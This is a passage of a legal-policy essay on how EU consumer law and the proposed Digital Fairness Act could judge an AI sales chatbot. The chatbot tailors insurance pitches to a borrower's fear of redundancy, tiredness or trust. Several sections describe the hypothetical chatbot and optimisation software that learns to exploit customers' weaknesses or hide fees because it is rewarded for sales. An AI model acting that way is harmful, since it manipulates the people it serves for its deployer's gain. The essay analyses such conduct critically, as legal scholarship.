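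Supplying evidence would also be a burden for small businesses, which mostly buy chatbots from other companies and may be unable to explain them. BEUC's 2022 paper suggests that when a trader sells through an online marketplace, the marketplace could have to supply the evidence. The same rule would work for chatbot suppliers, and shops could insist on it in their contracts. Requiring complainants to show real signs of a problem at the start would limit speculative complaints. A transcript together with test conversations showing a suspicious pattern might be enough, but regretting a purchase should not be.

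### Requiring logs

Courts in EU representative actions can already order a trader to disclose material under its control, but neither that power nor a duty to explain helps much if the trader has deleted the conversations. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include software that assesses a borrower's creditworthiness, but generally not a chatbot that sells the borrower optional insurance.

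Storing text costs little. A 3,000-word conversation takes up about 20 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a phone. Keeping old versions of a model working costs more, especially if the lender rents the model from a developer that retires it. Lawyers would also have to remove other people's personal details before disclosure.

Privacy is a more serious concern, since customers tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and fears of losing their jobs. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge*, a statement for the technology trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) argues that the DFA's wider definition of vulnerability could force companies to monitor users and process sensitive data. This would conflict with data minimisation, the principle that a company should process no more personal data than it needs. The same objection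 could be raised against a duty to log conversations, and hackers as well as regulators would seek access to the logs.

The objection is weaker when it comes from a company that already keeps conversations to train its sales software, as the lender does. The law could let customers download their own transcripts and require the company to delete its copies after a few months unless someone complains. A random sample would be enough for longer-term supervision. If the lender kept 1% of a million conversations, with names removed, an opening used on one customer in a thousand would appear about ten times. The sample probably wouldn't include Anna's conversation, so she would have to rely on her own copy if she complained after the lender had deleted its copy.

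Traders will also object that logs expose trade secrets. The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the individual may see. A judge could inspect the lender's scoring method in the same way without passing it to competitors.

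### Treating the targeting rule as the practice

Anna, Ben and Carla read different messages, but the lender used the same system to choose all three. Their lawyers could therefore challenge the rule the system used instead of challenging each message separately. Sometimes that rule will be in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. If the lender's prompt included an instruction to mention the cost of insurance only when asked, that instruction would have applied to every customer, whatever words the chatbot used.

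This approach has some support in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. The Supreme Court said that a biased test given to all applicants would raise a common question, unlike the separate decisions of Walmart's managers. A chatbot trained to select the opening most likely to end in a sale is closer to that test than to managers who each decide in their own way.

The lender could answer that customers respond to messages, not to a rule they never see, and that telling a chatbot to sell is no more unlawful than paying staff a commission. A customer who received a harmless description should not win damages because someone else received a manipulative one. The prompt may also be innocuous. Training on past sales shaped the chatbot's behavior, so the real rule lies partly in the model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

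Lawyers would then need the training objective, a description of the data the chatbot could use and the results of tests on the finished system. The objective and the description need not contain any customer's personal data, so this approach is less intrusive than collecting everybody's conversations. They could also cost less to examine than a million transcripts. But if the court finds only that the lender trained its chatbot to sell, it has a common question but no reason yet to call the practice unfair.

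If a court did find the rule unfair, it could order the lender to stop before deciding who had lost money. Suppose 100,000 customers used the chatbot and 14% bought insurance, compared with 10% in a randomised group that received a plain description. The chatbot must have persuaded at least 4,000 of the 14,000 buyers, but nobody can tell which ones. Automatic refunds for all 14,000 would make the lender pay for many sales it would have made anyway. The court could instead let every buyer keep the insurance or cancel it for a refund, with a deduction for the cover already received. Buyers who are glad to have the insurance would probably keep it, and Anna could get a refund without proving that the chatbot changed her decision.

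## Proposals to fit the legal standard to the individual

Even if Anna obtains the full record of her conversation, including the openings the chatbot rejected, a judge still has to decide whose reaction to the redundancy figures matters. Several proposals keep an imagined person in the test, but some make that person less careful and others make the person more like Anna. The proposals differ widely in how much a court would have to learn about her.

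### Treating every consumer as potentially vulnerable

The UCPD treats vulnerable consumers as exceptions, but Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that vulnerability is the norm online. They use the term "digital vulnerability" to describe how data-driven and adaptive selling can make any consumer vulnerable, whatever their personal traits. The vulnerability comes from the design of the shop, the unequal relationship between seller and customer, and the data the seller holds. Anna would be in the same position even with a degree in finance, because the lender decides what she sees and when, learns more about her with every message, and knows what worked on earlier customers.

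The idea draws on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that anyone with a body can suffer injury or misfortune, so vulnerability is not a defect of particular groups. By contrast, the directive's list of infirmity, age and credulity covers only the consumer's own characteristics. Helberger and colleagues object that it leaves out how often someone encounters a practice and how much it could hurt them. They add that even consumers who fit the list gain little, because selling to vulnerable people is generally not unfair in itself and creates no extra duties for the trader. The consumers' vulnerability only changes the perspective from which a judge assesses the practice.

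If a court adopted the concept of digital vulnerability, Anna would not have to show that she belonged to a vulnerable group, and neither would Carla, whose tiredness fitted the directive's list badly. The court would assume that the chatbot could steer any applicant and would focus on whether the lender had exploited this. The experiments on AI selling give this assumption some support, since a chatbot that knew nothing about its users in advance got most of them to choose the books it was promoting.

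But if everyone is vulnerable, we cannot use vulnerability to distinguish an unfair message from a fair one. A borrower who read the redundancy figures and declined the insurance would be vulnerable, just as Anna was, and so would one whom the chatbot talked into a cheaper loan. The legal scholar Norbert Reich, whom Helberger and colleagues cite, wanted to keep vulnerability separate from ordinary consumer weakness because he feared stretching the concept too far. Fineman also concedes that people experience universal vulnerability differently.

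Supporters can reply that digital vulnerability was always meant to describe what traders do with their power. Helberger has since developed the concept in that direction. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) want the law to state that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches a trader's professional diligence, without asking for a new reference person. This answers the objection only if someone defines exploitation, which is about as hard as defining vulnerability.

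### An individual standard or a lower general one?

BEUC asks legislators to redefine the average consumer so that the term reflects the potential vulnerability of all consumers online, in wording that can evolve. It considers the *Compass Banca* ruling helpful but too weak, because the ruling allows for cognitive biases without obliging courts to recognise the many things that can make people vulnerable. BEUC also notes that newer EU laws already take people's circumstances into account. The AI Act refers to a person's "specific social or economic situation", and the rules on political advertising mention messages timed for moments when people are receptive to them.

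The Dutch regulator ACM made a similar request in its *Summary input from The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2025), arguing that businesses should base their compliance on the finding that people are boundedly rational. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Netherlands*, ACM later suggested a definition under which consumers "have limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often use mental shortcuts to make decisions.

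The Dutch wording would mainly change what a court presumes. Under *Compass Banca*, the judge presumes a reasonably careful consumer until a regulator presents behavioural evidence that a bias distorts the average consumer's choices. Under the ACM's wording, the judge would presume limited attention from the start. Carla would benefit most, because the court would assess a one-tap offer at the end of a long application by its effect on a reader who is short of time. Ben might benefit too, since doing what an adviser recommends is a common mental shortcut. Anna's fear of redundancy is harder to fit within the wording, although the draft also mentions other psychological processes, which could cover almost anything.

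The Dutch proposal would still set a general standard, though a lower one. The imagined consumer would have limited attention whoever the real customer was, so the judge would not need to know anything about Carla's evening. This is probably the proposal's greatest strength, because the lender could comply by giving every customer a pause before the insurance offer, without working out who was tired.

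BEUC's wording could mean either a general or an individual standard. If all consumers are potentially vulnerable, a court could presume that everyone needs more protection, or it could examine whether the particular customer was vulnerable at the time. BEUC's complaint that *Compass Banca* does not provide a differentiated understanding of consumers suggests an individual standard, while its call for consistent application across the EU suggests a general one.

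A lower general standard would still miss some tailoring, because the chatbot could save its one-tap offer for people who are more inattentive than the standard assumes. Lowering the standard further would leave fewer such people, but it would also prohibit more sales practices that most customers handle easily. At the extreme, the law would return to the helpless consumer of the old German cases. If the change applied only to online selling, a lender could also lawfully say something in a branch that it could not say on its website. BEUC would answer that a website, unlike a leaflet in a branch, can continually test and adjust its approach.

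Some reformers think that judges could lower the standard without new legislation. Ferretti (2025), in *The Consumer Image under EU law*, calls the recent proposals overly complex and politically questionable, and suggests interpreting the existing standard to mean a consumer with bounded rationality and a latent vulnerability. This would avoid years of negotiation, but it depends on national judges adopting the same interpretation, and so far they have had considerable freedom to interpret the standard differently.

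Both organisations would benefit from their proposals. BEUC's members bring cases on behalf of consumers, and the ACM would win its own cases more easily if it no longer had to prove that people are inattentive. But the evidence of inattention is strong enough that requiring proof in every case seems wasteful.

### More protection where advertising is concentrated

The reference person could also depend on the market. In *Neutralizing Online Behavioural Advertising*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a stricter average-consumer test for targeted advertising when the market is dominated by a few intermediaries, companies such as Google that decide which advertisement each person sees. The test would be stricter on the trader because the judge would imagine a less rational consumer.

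The argument begins with the economics of targeted advertising, which can help people find products they want and make it worthwhile to serve more customers, but can also help sellers charge some people more or exploit their errors. Laux and colleagues give extroversion as an example of an exploitable trait, citing research that links it in investors with a willingness to pay more for financial assets and to buy more of them when they are overpriced. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends partly on how much competition there is. A dominant intermediary's interests can diverge from those of consumers, who may then see fewer "non-personalised outside options", meaning advertisements that do not play on their inferred weaknesses. Without these alternatives, people are less able to escape a manipulative offer by finding a better one.

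The legal part relies on the existing targeted-group test. If an advertiser selects people because its software predicts a certain irrational response, the judge would assume that the average member of the group responds that way. This looks circular, because the group consists of people chosen for their susceptibility. Laux and colleagues reply that the advertiser drew the group's boundary, so the court only relies on the advertiser's own prediction. This is a good answer to the earlier difficulty of deciding how narrow a group should be, and it gives the judge a better basis than intuition.

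However, predicting that someone will buy does not show that the purchase would be a mistake. The lender's software may score Anna highly because people who fear redundancy have a good reason to want payment insurance. The judge would still have to distinguish customers who respond to a message because it is relevant to them from those who respond because it frightens them. Laux and colleagues also assume that targeted advertising can influence people, but leave open how well it works. The small gains from tailoring in the political experiments are a reason to check that assumption before presuming that a group behaves irrationally.

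Suppose Anna found her loan through an advertising network that handles most online loan advertisements in her country and that selected her as someone worried about work. The judge would examine how dominant the network was and whether she would still have seen ordinary offers. If not, the judge would assess the advertisement from the perspective of a borrower as anxious as the network predicted. In the chatbot conversation, the lender is not an advertising intermediary and may have only 2% of the loan market, but Anna hears from no other seller within its chat window. Extending the proposal to chatbots would therefore require a different idea of market power.

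The proposal would also make cases slower and more expensive, since economists often argue for years about how to define a market. It is also unclear whether competition protects people from manipulation. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition can push sellers to exploit customers' weaknesses, because sellers who refuse lose business to those who do it. If they are right, Anna may need just as much protection from a small lender in a crowded market.

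### A different rule for each person

Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat go furthest in *Personalized Law* (2021), where they imagine legal rules tailored to each person using data about them. Better doctors would have to meet a higher standard of care, the drinking age would depend on how reckless a young person was likely to be, and borrowers would receive disclosures suited to their needs and abilities. The most vulnerable consumers would receive the strongest protection.

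In the insurance example, the law might require the lender to wait a day before selling to Carla, to tell Ben how much it earns from each policy, and to give Anna the actual redundancy rate among people in her job. An experienced borrower might get no special protection. A court would look up the rule that applied to the customer and check whether the lender had followed it, rather than imagine anyone's reaction.

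The attraction of fitting the legal standard to the individual is accuracy. Suppose that 20 in every 100 customers are hurried, and that a compulsory one-day wait saves each of them 50 euros on average and costs each of the others 10 euros in inconvenience. The table shows the net benefit per 100 customers.

| Who has to wait | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 |
| Everybody | €200 |
| Only hurried customers, all identified correctly | €1,000 |
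| Customers identified as hurried, 80% of each type classified correctly | €640 |
| Customers identified as hurried, 60% of each type classified correctly | €280 |

A personalised rule does better than a uniform one even when it often misclassifies people. But at 60% accuracy, its advantage over making everybody wait is only 80 cents per customer. Collecting and protecting the data and hearing appeals against classifications could easily cost more than that.

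Personalised law would also change how people behave. Customers might act confused to gain a right to a refund, or type quickly and confidently to avoid a wait. The seller has a stronger incentive to interfere with the classification, because it profits whenever a customer loses protection. For example, EU investment law gives professional investors less protection than ordinary ones, and some ordinary investors can ask for professional status. In 2019, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, expressed concern that some sellers of risky contracts were promoting that option to their customers.

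Equality is more contested. Giving Ben and Carla different rights after they buy the same policy at the same price seems to violate equality before the law. Defenders of personalised law can reply that a uniform rule also treats people unequally, because it suits some much better than others. But the data that predict vulnerability will often correlate with poverty, ethnicity or disability. The lender might then avoid customers who have stronger rights or charge them more, leaving some of the people the law meant to help worse off. Legislators could forbid this, but they would then need to monitor the lender's prices as well as its messages.

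Finally, a personalised rule for Carla requires the state, or a company acting on its instructions, to keep a profile of her similar to the lender's. Mocanu and Sibony's objections to giving the law such a detailed picture of a consumer apply fully here.

### Taking the victim as found

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already takes account of individual weakness in one respect. A wrongdoer must take the victim as found, so someone who carelessly injures a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned an English worker's lip because his employer had failed to protect him properly. The burn triggered cancer in tissue already prone to it, and he died. The court held the employer liable for his death, even though only the burn was foreseeable.

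This rule determines the extent of the damages after a court has found a wrong, not whether there was one. The worker's employer was at fault because molten metal foreseeably burns people, and would have been at fault whatever the state of his lip. People need to know beforehand how careful to be, so a standard of conduct has to rest on things they can know. Once someone has broken it, either the wrongdoer or the victim must bear the unexpected part of the loss, and it seems fairer that the wrongdoer does.

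Anna therefore could not use this rule to show that the redundancy figures were an unfair way to sell insurance. If a court found them unfair on other grounds, the rule would support compensating her in full, even if the premiums had caused her an unusually large loss, such as losing her flat after missing a rent payment.

A different line of tort cases is closer to the chatbot's situation. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker who was blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a chip of metal flew into it. His employer did not normally provide goggles for that work. The House of Lords held that because the employer knew about his eye, it had to consider the greater harm an accident would do to him. Here the individual's condition did help determine whether there was a wrong. Like the old American rule on a listener's "peculiarities", the case supports tailoring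 the standard to what the defendant knew about the victim, which is much narrower than tailoring it to everything about the victim.

### Goanta's four objections

In *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, the legal scholar Catalina Goanta accepts that even a well-informed consumer is no match for a large platform, but opposes making vulnerability a personal legal status. Adapting the law to individuals is an old practice. Roman courts used good faith as a defence against fraud and duress, and German law still has a general good-faith clause. These rules let judges correct unfair results in particular cases without rewriting the whole system, though they make the law somewhat less certain.

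Goanta's first concern is that if anyone can be vulnerable online, the category loses its meaning, and attention to individual circumstances may crowd out protection for those who need the most help, such as children, people with addictions and people with poor digital skills. Courts already interpret the average consumer inconsistently, so it is doubtful that they would do better with a more precise benchmark. The concern about crowding out applies most directly to universal vulnerability. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by keeping special rules for such groups alongside a lower general standard, although regulators with limited budgets would still have to choose which cases to bring.

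The second objection is that if obligations depend on opaque assessments of individuals, businesses won't know what they must do and consumers won't know what they are owed. Goanta expects lower courts in different member states to personalise vulnerability in different ways. This uncertainty would be a serious problem for personalised law and for any test built around the actual Carla. It matters much less for the Dutch proposal, which treats everyone as having the same limited attention.

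The third objection concerns accuracy. Software has become measurably better at tasks such as transcribing speech, but Goanta considers predictions of people's future behaviour or susceptibility too unreliable to have legal consequences for individuals. Tailored selling can still do harm, because a seller can profit from predictions that are too crude for a court. In the earlier example, a chatbot that recognised the right type of customer only 60% of the time sold much more than one that guessed. If a law assigned rights with the same accuracy, two customers in five would get the wrong ones. The trader's crude profile of Carla can therefore be a reason to regulate the trader, but it is a poor basis for defining her rights.

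Lastly, Goanta thinks that the focus on interfaces and algorithms distracts from people who lie. Influencers fail to disclose that companies pay them, and followers buy things because they feel they know the influencers personally. Acting against hidden advertisements doesn't require redefining the consumer. This is a fair point about priorities, and the experiments on AI selling support it, since hidden promotion had much larger effects than any measured gain from tailoring. But this focus on lying does not help Anna, Ben or Carla, because nobody lied to them.

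Goanta suggests starting instead from *Compass Banca*, and reads the ruling as having already lowered the diligence the law expects of the average consumer. Whether the ruling is enough depends largely on how much evidence national courts require before they accept that a bias has distorted a choice.

### Keeping the present test

In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) make the most detailed case for keeping the average-consumer standard. They conclude that *Compass Banca* showed the standard is flexible enough to account for behavioural evidence and situational factors, and they would write the recent case law into the new statute, for example in its recitals. They accept that the line between average and vulnerable consumers is increasingly hard to draw online. But they warn that declaring everyone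 vulnerable would make vulnerability legally irrelevant, and they would rather judges consider digital vulnerability when applying the average-consumer test.

This would change little for Anna in court. The judge could consider the lender's control over the conversation but would still need evidence that the redundancy figures distorted an average borrower's choice. Recitals guide interpretation but create no rights of their own, so a reluctant judge could give them little weight. Their advantage is that lawyers could keep relying on more than twenty-five years of case law.

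Busch and colleagues recommend codifying a flexible, situational reading of vulnerability, adding specific protections for minors, and prohibiting personalised advertising that exploits a consumer's specific vulnerabilities, including temporary ones such as an emotional state. Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. Such companies might dislike these recommendations, and the report states that the members bear no responsibility for its contents.

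Industry groups defend the present definitions more firmly. CCIA Europe's *Navigating the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) argues that these definitions already let courts deal with common and foreseeable weaknesses, and that companies cannot anticipate every customer's momentary circumstances. It says that including emotional distress in the definition of vulnerability would make the law much less predictable. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another technology trade association, warns that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards. Osborne Clarke adds that with several benchmarks, companies and courts may not know which one applies.

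CCIA Europe represents computer, communications and internet companies, many of which earn money from personalisation. Predictability is still a real benefit, and small sellers without legal departments probably need it most. The association's evidence that consumers can protect themselves is weaker. In a survey it commissioned of 10,500 Europeans, 76% said they had cancelled paid services they found deceptive. But people can only act on deception they recognise, and Anna cannot know that Ben received a different message.

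The industry's other main argument is about privacy, an objection already raised against the DFA's wider definition of vulnerability. In September 2026, CCIA organised a roundtable of officials, consumer groups, academics and companies. According to its *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), many participants agreed that identifying vulnerable people could involve sensitive data, such as information about their health or sexual orientation.

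This is a strong argument against requiring traders to assess every visitor, and therefore against personalised law. It has little force against the Dutch wording, which presumes the same limits in everyone, or against a ban on exploiting weaknesses a company has already inferred, because the company could comply by inferring less.

Busch and colleagues recommend a ban of that kind, which could protect Anna even if the law kept the average-consumer standard. If the ban covered sales conversations as well as advertisements, she would have to show that the chatbot had identified her fear of redundancy and exploited it, but the judge would not have to decide how a calmer borrower would have reacted to the same figures.

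## Rules that judge the system instead of the consumer

If a law banned companies from exploiting weaknesses they had inferred, a judge would have to examine what the lender trained its chatbot to do, which facts about customers the chatbot could use, and what the lender learned from its own tests. Several existing and proposed rules take this approach. A few of them can be applied without imagining a consumer, but most also depend on whether the system is likely to manipulate or harm people, so the judge still has to decide which people to consider.

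### Software that learns to deceive

*Deception by Design* (Willis, 2020) describes how online businesses now develop their sales methods. They collect data constantly, sell through screens they can change at any time, and use experiments and machine learning to find out what works. AI can also produce new material to test.

Suppose a shop's software tests twenty versions of a payment page. Nineteen show the delivery fee clearly and sell to 10% of visitors. The other puts the fee where many people overlook it and sells to 12%. Software rewarded for sales will eventually send everyone to that page, even though no employee wanted to hide the fee or knows why the page sells more. Willis argues that unless the law intervenes, this way of designing sales material will produce deception. Willis also thinks that digital sellers have a kind of immunity, because the usual methods of proving deception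 are harder to use online.

In a 2015 article on "performance-based consumer law", Willis suggested that companies should have to show, by testing real customers, that people understand what they are buying. Under such a rule, the lender would ask a random sample of insurance buyers what the cover costs and whether the loan depends on it. If too many answered wrongly, the lender would have to change its chatbot. The regulator would not need to read the conversations or have a theory of how people read them, and it wouldn't matter that every customer had received different words.

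A comprehension test still needs a pass mark, which makes it a population-level standard. If the lender passes when 90% of buyers answer correctly, the remaining 10% could all be people the chatbot singled out because they were easy to confuse. The law could require a pass in every large subgroup, but someone would have to choose the subgroups. Anna, Ben and Carla would also pass the test, since each knew the price and knew that the insurance was optional.

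Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, is more cautious about new rules for "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure users into choices. Hurwitz argues that the worst ones almost certainly break existing consumer law, so authorities should use that law first and otherwise let designers and the market develop better practices. This approach works well for the hidden delivery fee, which a judge can recognise as misleading by looking at the page, but less well for the lender's chatbot, which hides nothing.

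### A duty to put the customer first

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers have a legal duty to put their clients' interests before their own, and some legal scholars would extend a similar duty to companies that hold personal data. Jack Balkin proposed treating these companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty, which would stop companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

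In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025), Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues apply this idea to website and app design. They observe that most people dislike dark patterns but disagree about which designs the law should examine. They argue that the wrong is self-dealing, in which a company uses its control over the design to benefit itself at the expense of someone vulnerable to it.

A court applying such a duty looks at whose interests the company served. An adviser who recommends a bad fund because it pays a high commission is disloyal whether the client is shrewd or careless. The lender trained its chatbot to close sales and never to check whether the insurance suited the customer, so the conflict of interest is visible in the training objective. Anna also mentioned redundancies while applying for a loan, and the lender used this to sell her something else. A duty of loyalty would apply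 in the same way to Anna, Ben and Carla, so the court would not need to assign any of them to a group.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to Balkin's proposal in a 2019 article. Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who want the company to earn as much as possible from its users, and directors cannot be loyal to both groups when their interests conflict. Legislators could reply that companies already obey many laws that reduce profits. But customers generally know that a shop, unlike a lawyer, is trying to sell them things. If every seller had to put the buyer first, ordinary selling would become unlawful.

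The duty therefore makes most sense where a company invites trust. By telling Ben what the lender's advisers usually recommend, the chatbot invited trust more strongly than a button that saves Carla a minute does. The court would also have to decide whether the sale was against the customer's interests, and Anna might be glad to have the insurance. If the judge decided this by asking whether borrowers in her position generally benefit from it, the judge would again be relying on a typical person, this time to measure harm.

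The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, contains a narrow duty of this kind. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases or none. But if the provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the software would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. The law firm calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

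A court can apply Article 26 without imagining a consumer, because it can check whether there was a payment, a disclosure and a confirmation. The article applies to a shop's own assistant as well as to independent ones. It excludes financial services, so it would not apply to the lender's insurance. It would have been particularly useful to Ben there, because he might have reacted differently to the advisers' recommendation if he had known what the lender earned from it.

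### The average consumer in the Digital Fairness Act

The DFA would repeal the UCPD but keep most of its content. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the new regulation carries over the substance of the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing blacklist. The general clause refers to the average consumer, so that standard should carry over too. The debate over whether to redefine the average consumer, as BEUC requested, does not seem to have produced a new general test.

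The DFA would instead reduce the number of cases that need the average-consumer test. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that, under Article 5(4)(c), breaching any of the nearly twenty new obligations in the digital fairness chapter would be unfair in itself. A judge who found a breach would not have to ask how the average consumer would have reacted.

The proposal also rewrites the test for vulnerable consumers in Article 5(3). It replaces infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this addition comes from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices. Under the new test, a person's situation can determine whose perspective the judge takes.

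Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances, and not just categories such as age, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, is less satisfied in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The paper discusses the new test under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough" and stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to pressure.

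That complaint has some basis in the wording. The Commission's 2021 guidance described vulnerability as dynamic and situational, without requiring the situation to be grave. Carla's tiredness fits the guidance but would hardly count as a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair her judgement. Ben could still rely on credulity. Anna's position would improve somewhat, since she could argue that the threat of redundancy was a grave circumstance, although that argument would be easier if she had already lost her job. If the DFA leaves the rest of Article 5(3) unchanged, the judge would still have to find that people like her form a clearly identifiable group.

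CCIA Europe objects that the new test is too broad. According to Peters, the association believes that the definition could cover addiction and financial distress, and that companies would have to foresee such conditions without knowing how to identify them. Albane Vannier, its policy manager, calls the definition "vague, dynamic, and subjective". The objection about foreseeability is weak for the lender, because it trained its chatbot to respond to worries like Anna's. It is stronger for a small shop that keeps no customer profiles, and a court could take this into account when deciding what the shop should reasonably have foreseen.

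### Does a conversation count as an interface?

Article 10 of the DFA would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the UCPD or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Commission also expects Article 10 to absorb an existing rule on distance contracts for financial services, so it should apply to a lender.

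It is less clear whether Article 10 covers what a chatbot says. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and a similar definition in the DFA would include the chatbot. The ban also extends to "operating" an interface. Customers who do business with a chatbot choose and buy through the conversation, so a rule that excluded the chatbot's words would leave out most of the interface.

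The lender could answer that interface rules concern buttons, layouts and menus, and that the general rules on misleading and aggressive selling already deal with sales talk. If every persuasive sentence on a screen counted as interface design, Article 10 would cover most of what those general rules cover. A court might well accept this argument for the text of an advertisement on a website. It is less convincing for a chatbot that chooses its words in response to the customer, because that choice is part of how the software works. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence in the final text.

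Even if Article 10 covers the chatbot, a judge has to decide whom the interface was likely to manipulate, because the prohibition refers to "consumers" without defining them. A judge could look at the people to whom the chatbot sends each opening, which would make the redundancy figures more troubling. But a judge used to consumer law might read "consumers" as average consumers. The word "otherwise" also suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of materially distorting behaviour. The lender could then argue that the court needs evidence of this distortion, which would raise the same measurement problems again.

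The new blacklist avoids this argument by listing ten deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Carla accepted the chatbot's first offer of insurance, but if she had declined and it had kept asking her to reconsider, nobody would have to establish how tired she was or what a typical borrower would have done.

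A rule that ignores effects can also prohibit harmless conduct. According to Peters, CCIA Europe fears that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication, an extra login check that protects accounts. The concern is fair, but an exception for security warnings would address it. The average-consumer test would let a judge allow these reminders without an exception, but only once a case reached court.

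Companies also invent new tricks faster than legislators can list them. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or change entries in the list of digital designs through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes about the limits of this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a complete ban on a practice may count as an essential element.

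For designs that encourage excessive use, the DFA relies more on the user. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI, and mainly requires companies to let people switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features.

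An off switch works for a user who notices the problem, finds the setting and wants to change it. That user closely resembles the average consumer. Compulsive users are probably the least likely to do all three. Turning autoplay off by default would protect them without anyone having to identify them, but it would also inconvenience the many people who like autoplay.

### Limits on profiling

Articles 12 and 13 of the DFA deal with tailoring more directly. Both concern profiling, which in EU data protection law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal characteristics such as health, interests or economic situation. The restrictions are much narrower than a general ban on tailored selling.

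Article 12 prohibits using profiling to target advertisements when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religious and political beliefs, and sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar limits on online platforms, and the DFA would extend them to other traders. Both prohibitions apply regardless of how an average person would respond to the advertisement.

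Anna's remark about redundancies, Ben's agreeable manner and Carla's typing do not belong to any special category. If Anna had mentioned an illness, the lender could not have used it in profiling to target advertisements at her. Even then, a court would have to decide whether an offer made during a conversation is the kind of advertising Article 12 covers.

Article 13 would ban a personalised price based on profiling if the price is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. All three customers paid the same price, so the article would not apply to them.

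The certainty requirement also leaves a gap for sellers who work with probabilities. Suppose 20 of every 100 borrowers are in financial distress, and a lender's software flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. It flags 16 distressed borrowers and 16 who are fine. Since half of the flags are wrong, the lender can't be reasonably certain that any particular flagged borrower is in distress. Yet the flagged group contains two and a half times the usual proportion of distressed borrowers, so charging that group more could be profitable.

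A lower threshold might make the lender liable for charging the usual personalised price to someone who had only a slight chance of being vulnerable, and the lender might start investigating customers to protect itself. Articles 12 and 13 are meant to prevent such investigations by stating that traders need not process additional personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. It might be better to prohibit using a prediction of distress to raise prices, however accurate the prediction is. The court could check whether the prediction was an input to the price, and the lender could comply by removing that input.

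EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains no such ban. Anna is the customer who loses most from this omission, because no special category covers her fear of losing her job. Under the broader ban, a judge would have had to distinguish advertisements that exploit a fear from those that merely offer something useful to a person who has it, but would at least have been examining the lender's conduct.

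In the German commentary *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), Dachwitz (2026) criticises the Commission for fixing a few problems while leaving consumers unprotected from online tracking and the trade in their data. Restricting tracking would make tailoring harder for every seller that buys profiles. It would do less about a chatbot that, like the lender's, gets the information it uses from the conversation.

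### Reactions to the proposal as a whole

The day before the proposal was published, BEUC supported it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Earlier that year, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC had asked for "fairness by design and by default" as part of traders' professional diligence. The Commission had explored such a duty, which Osborne Clarke describes as building consumer safeguards into every stage of product development. Under this duty, a court could ask whether the lender had checked its chatbot for manipulative behaviour before putting it online. DIGITALEUROPE opposed the duty as too vague and argued that existing laws address manipulative design, false urgency and subscription traps.

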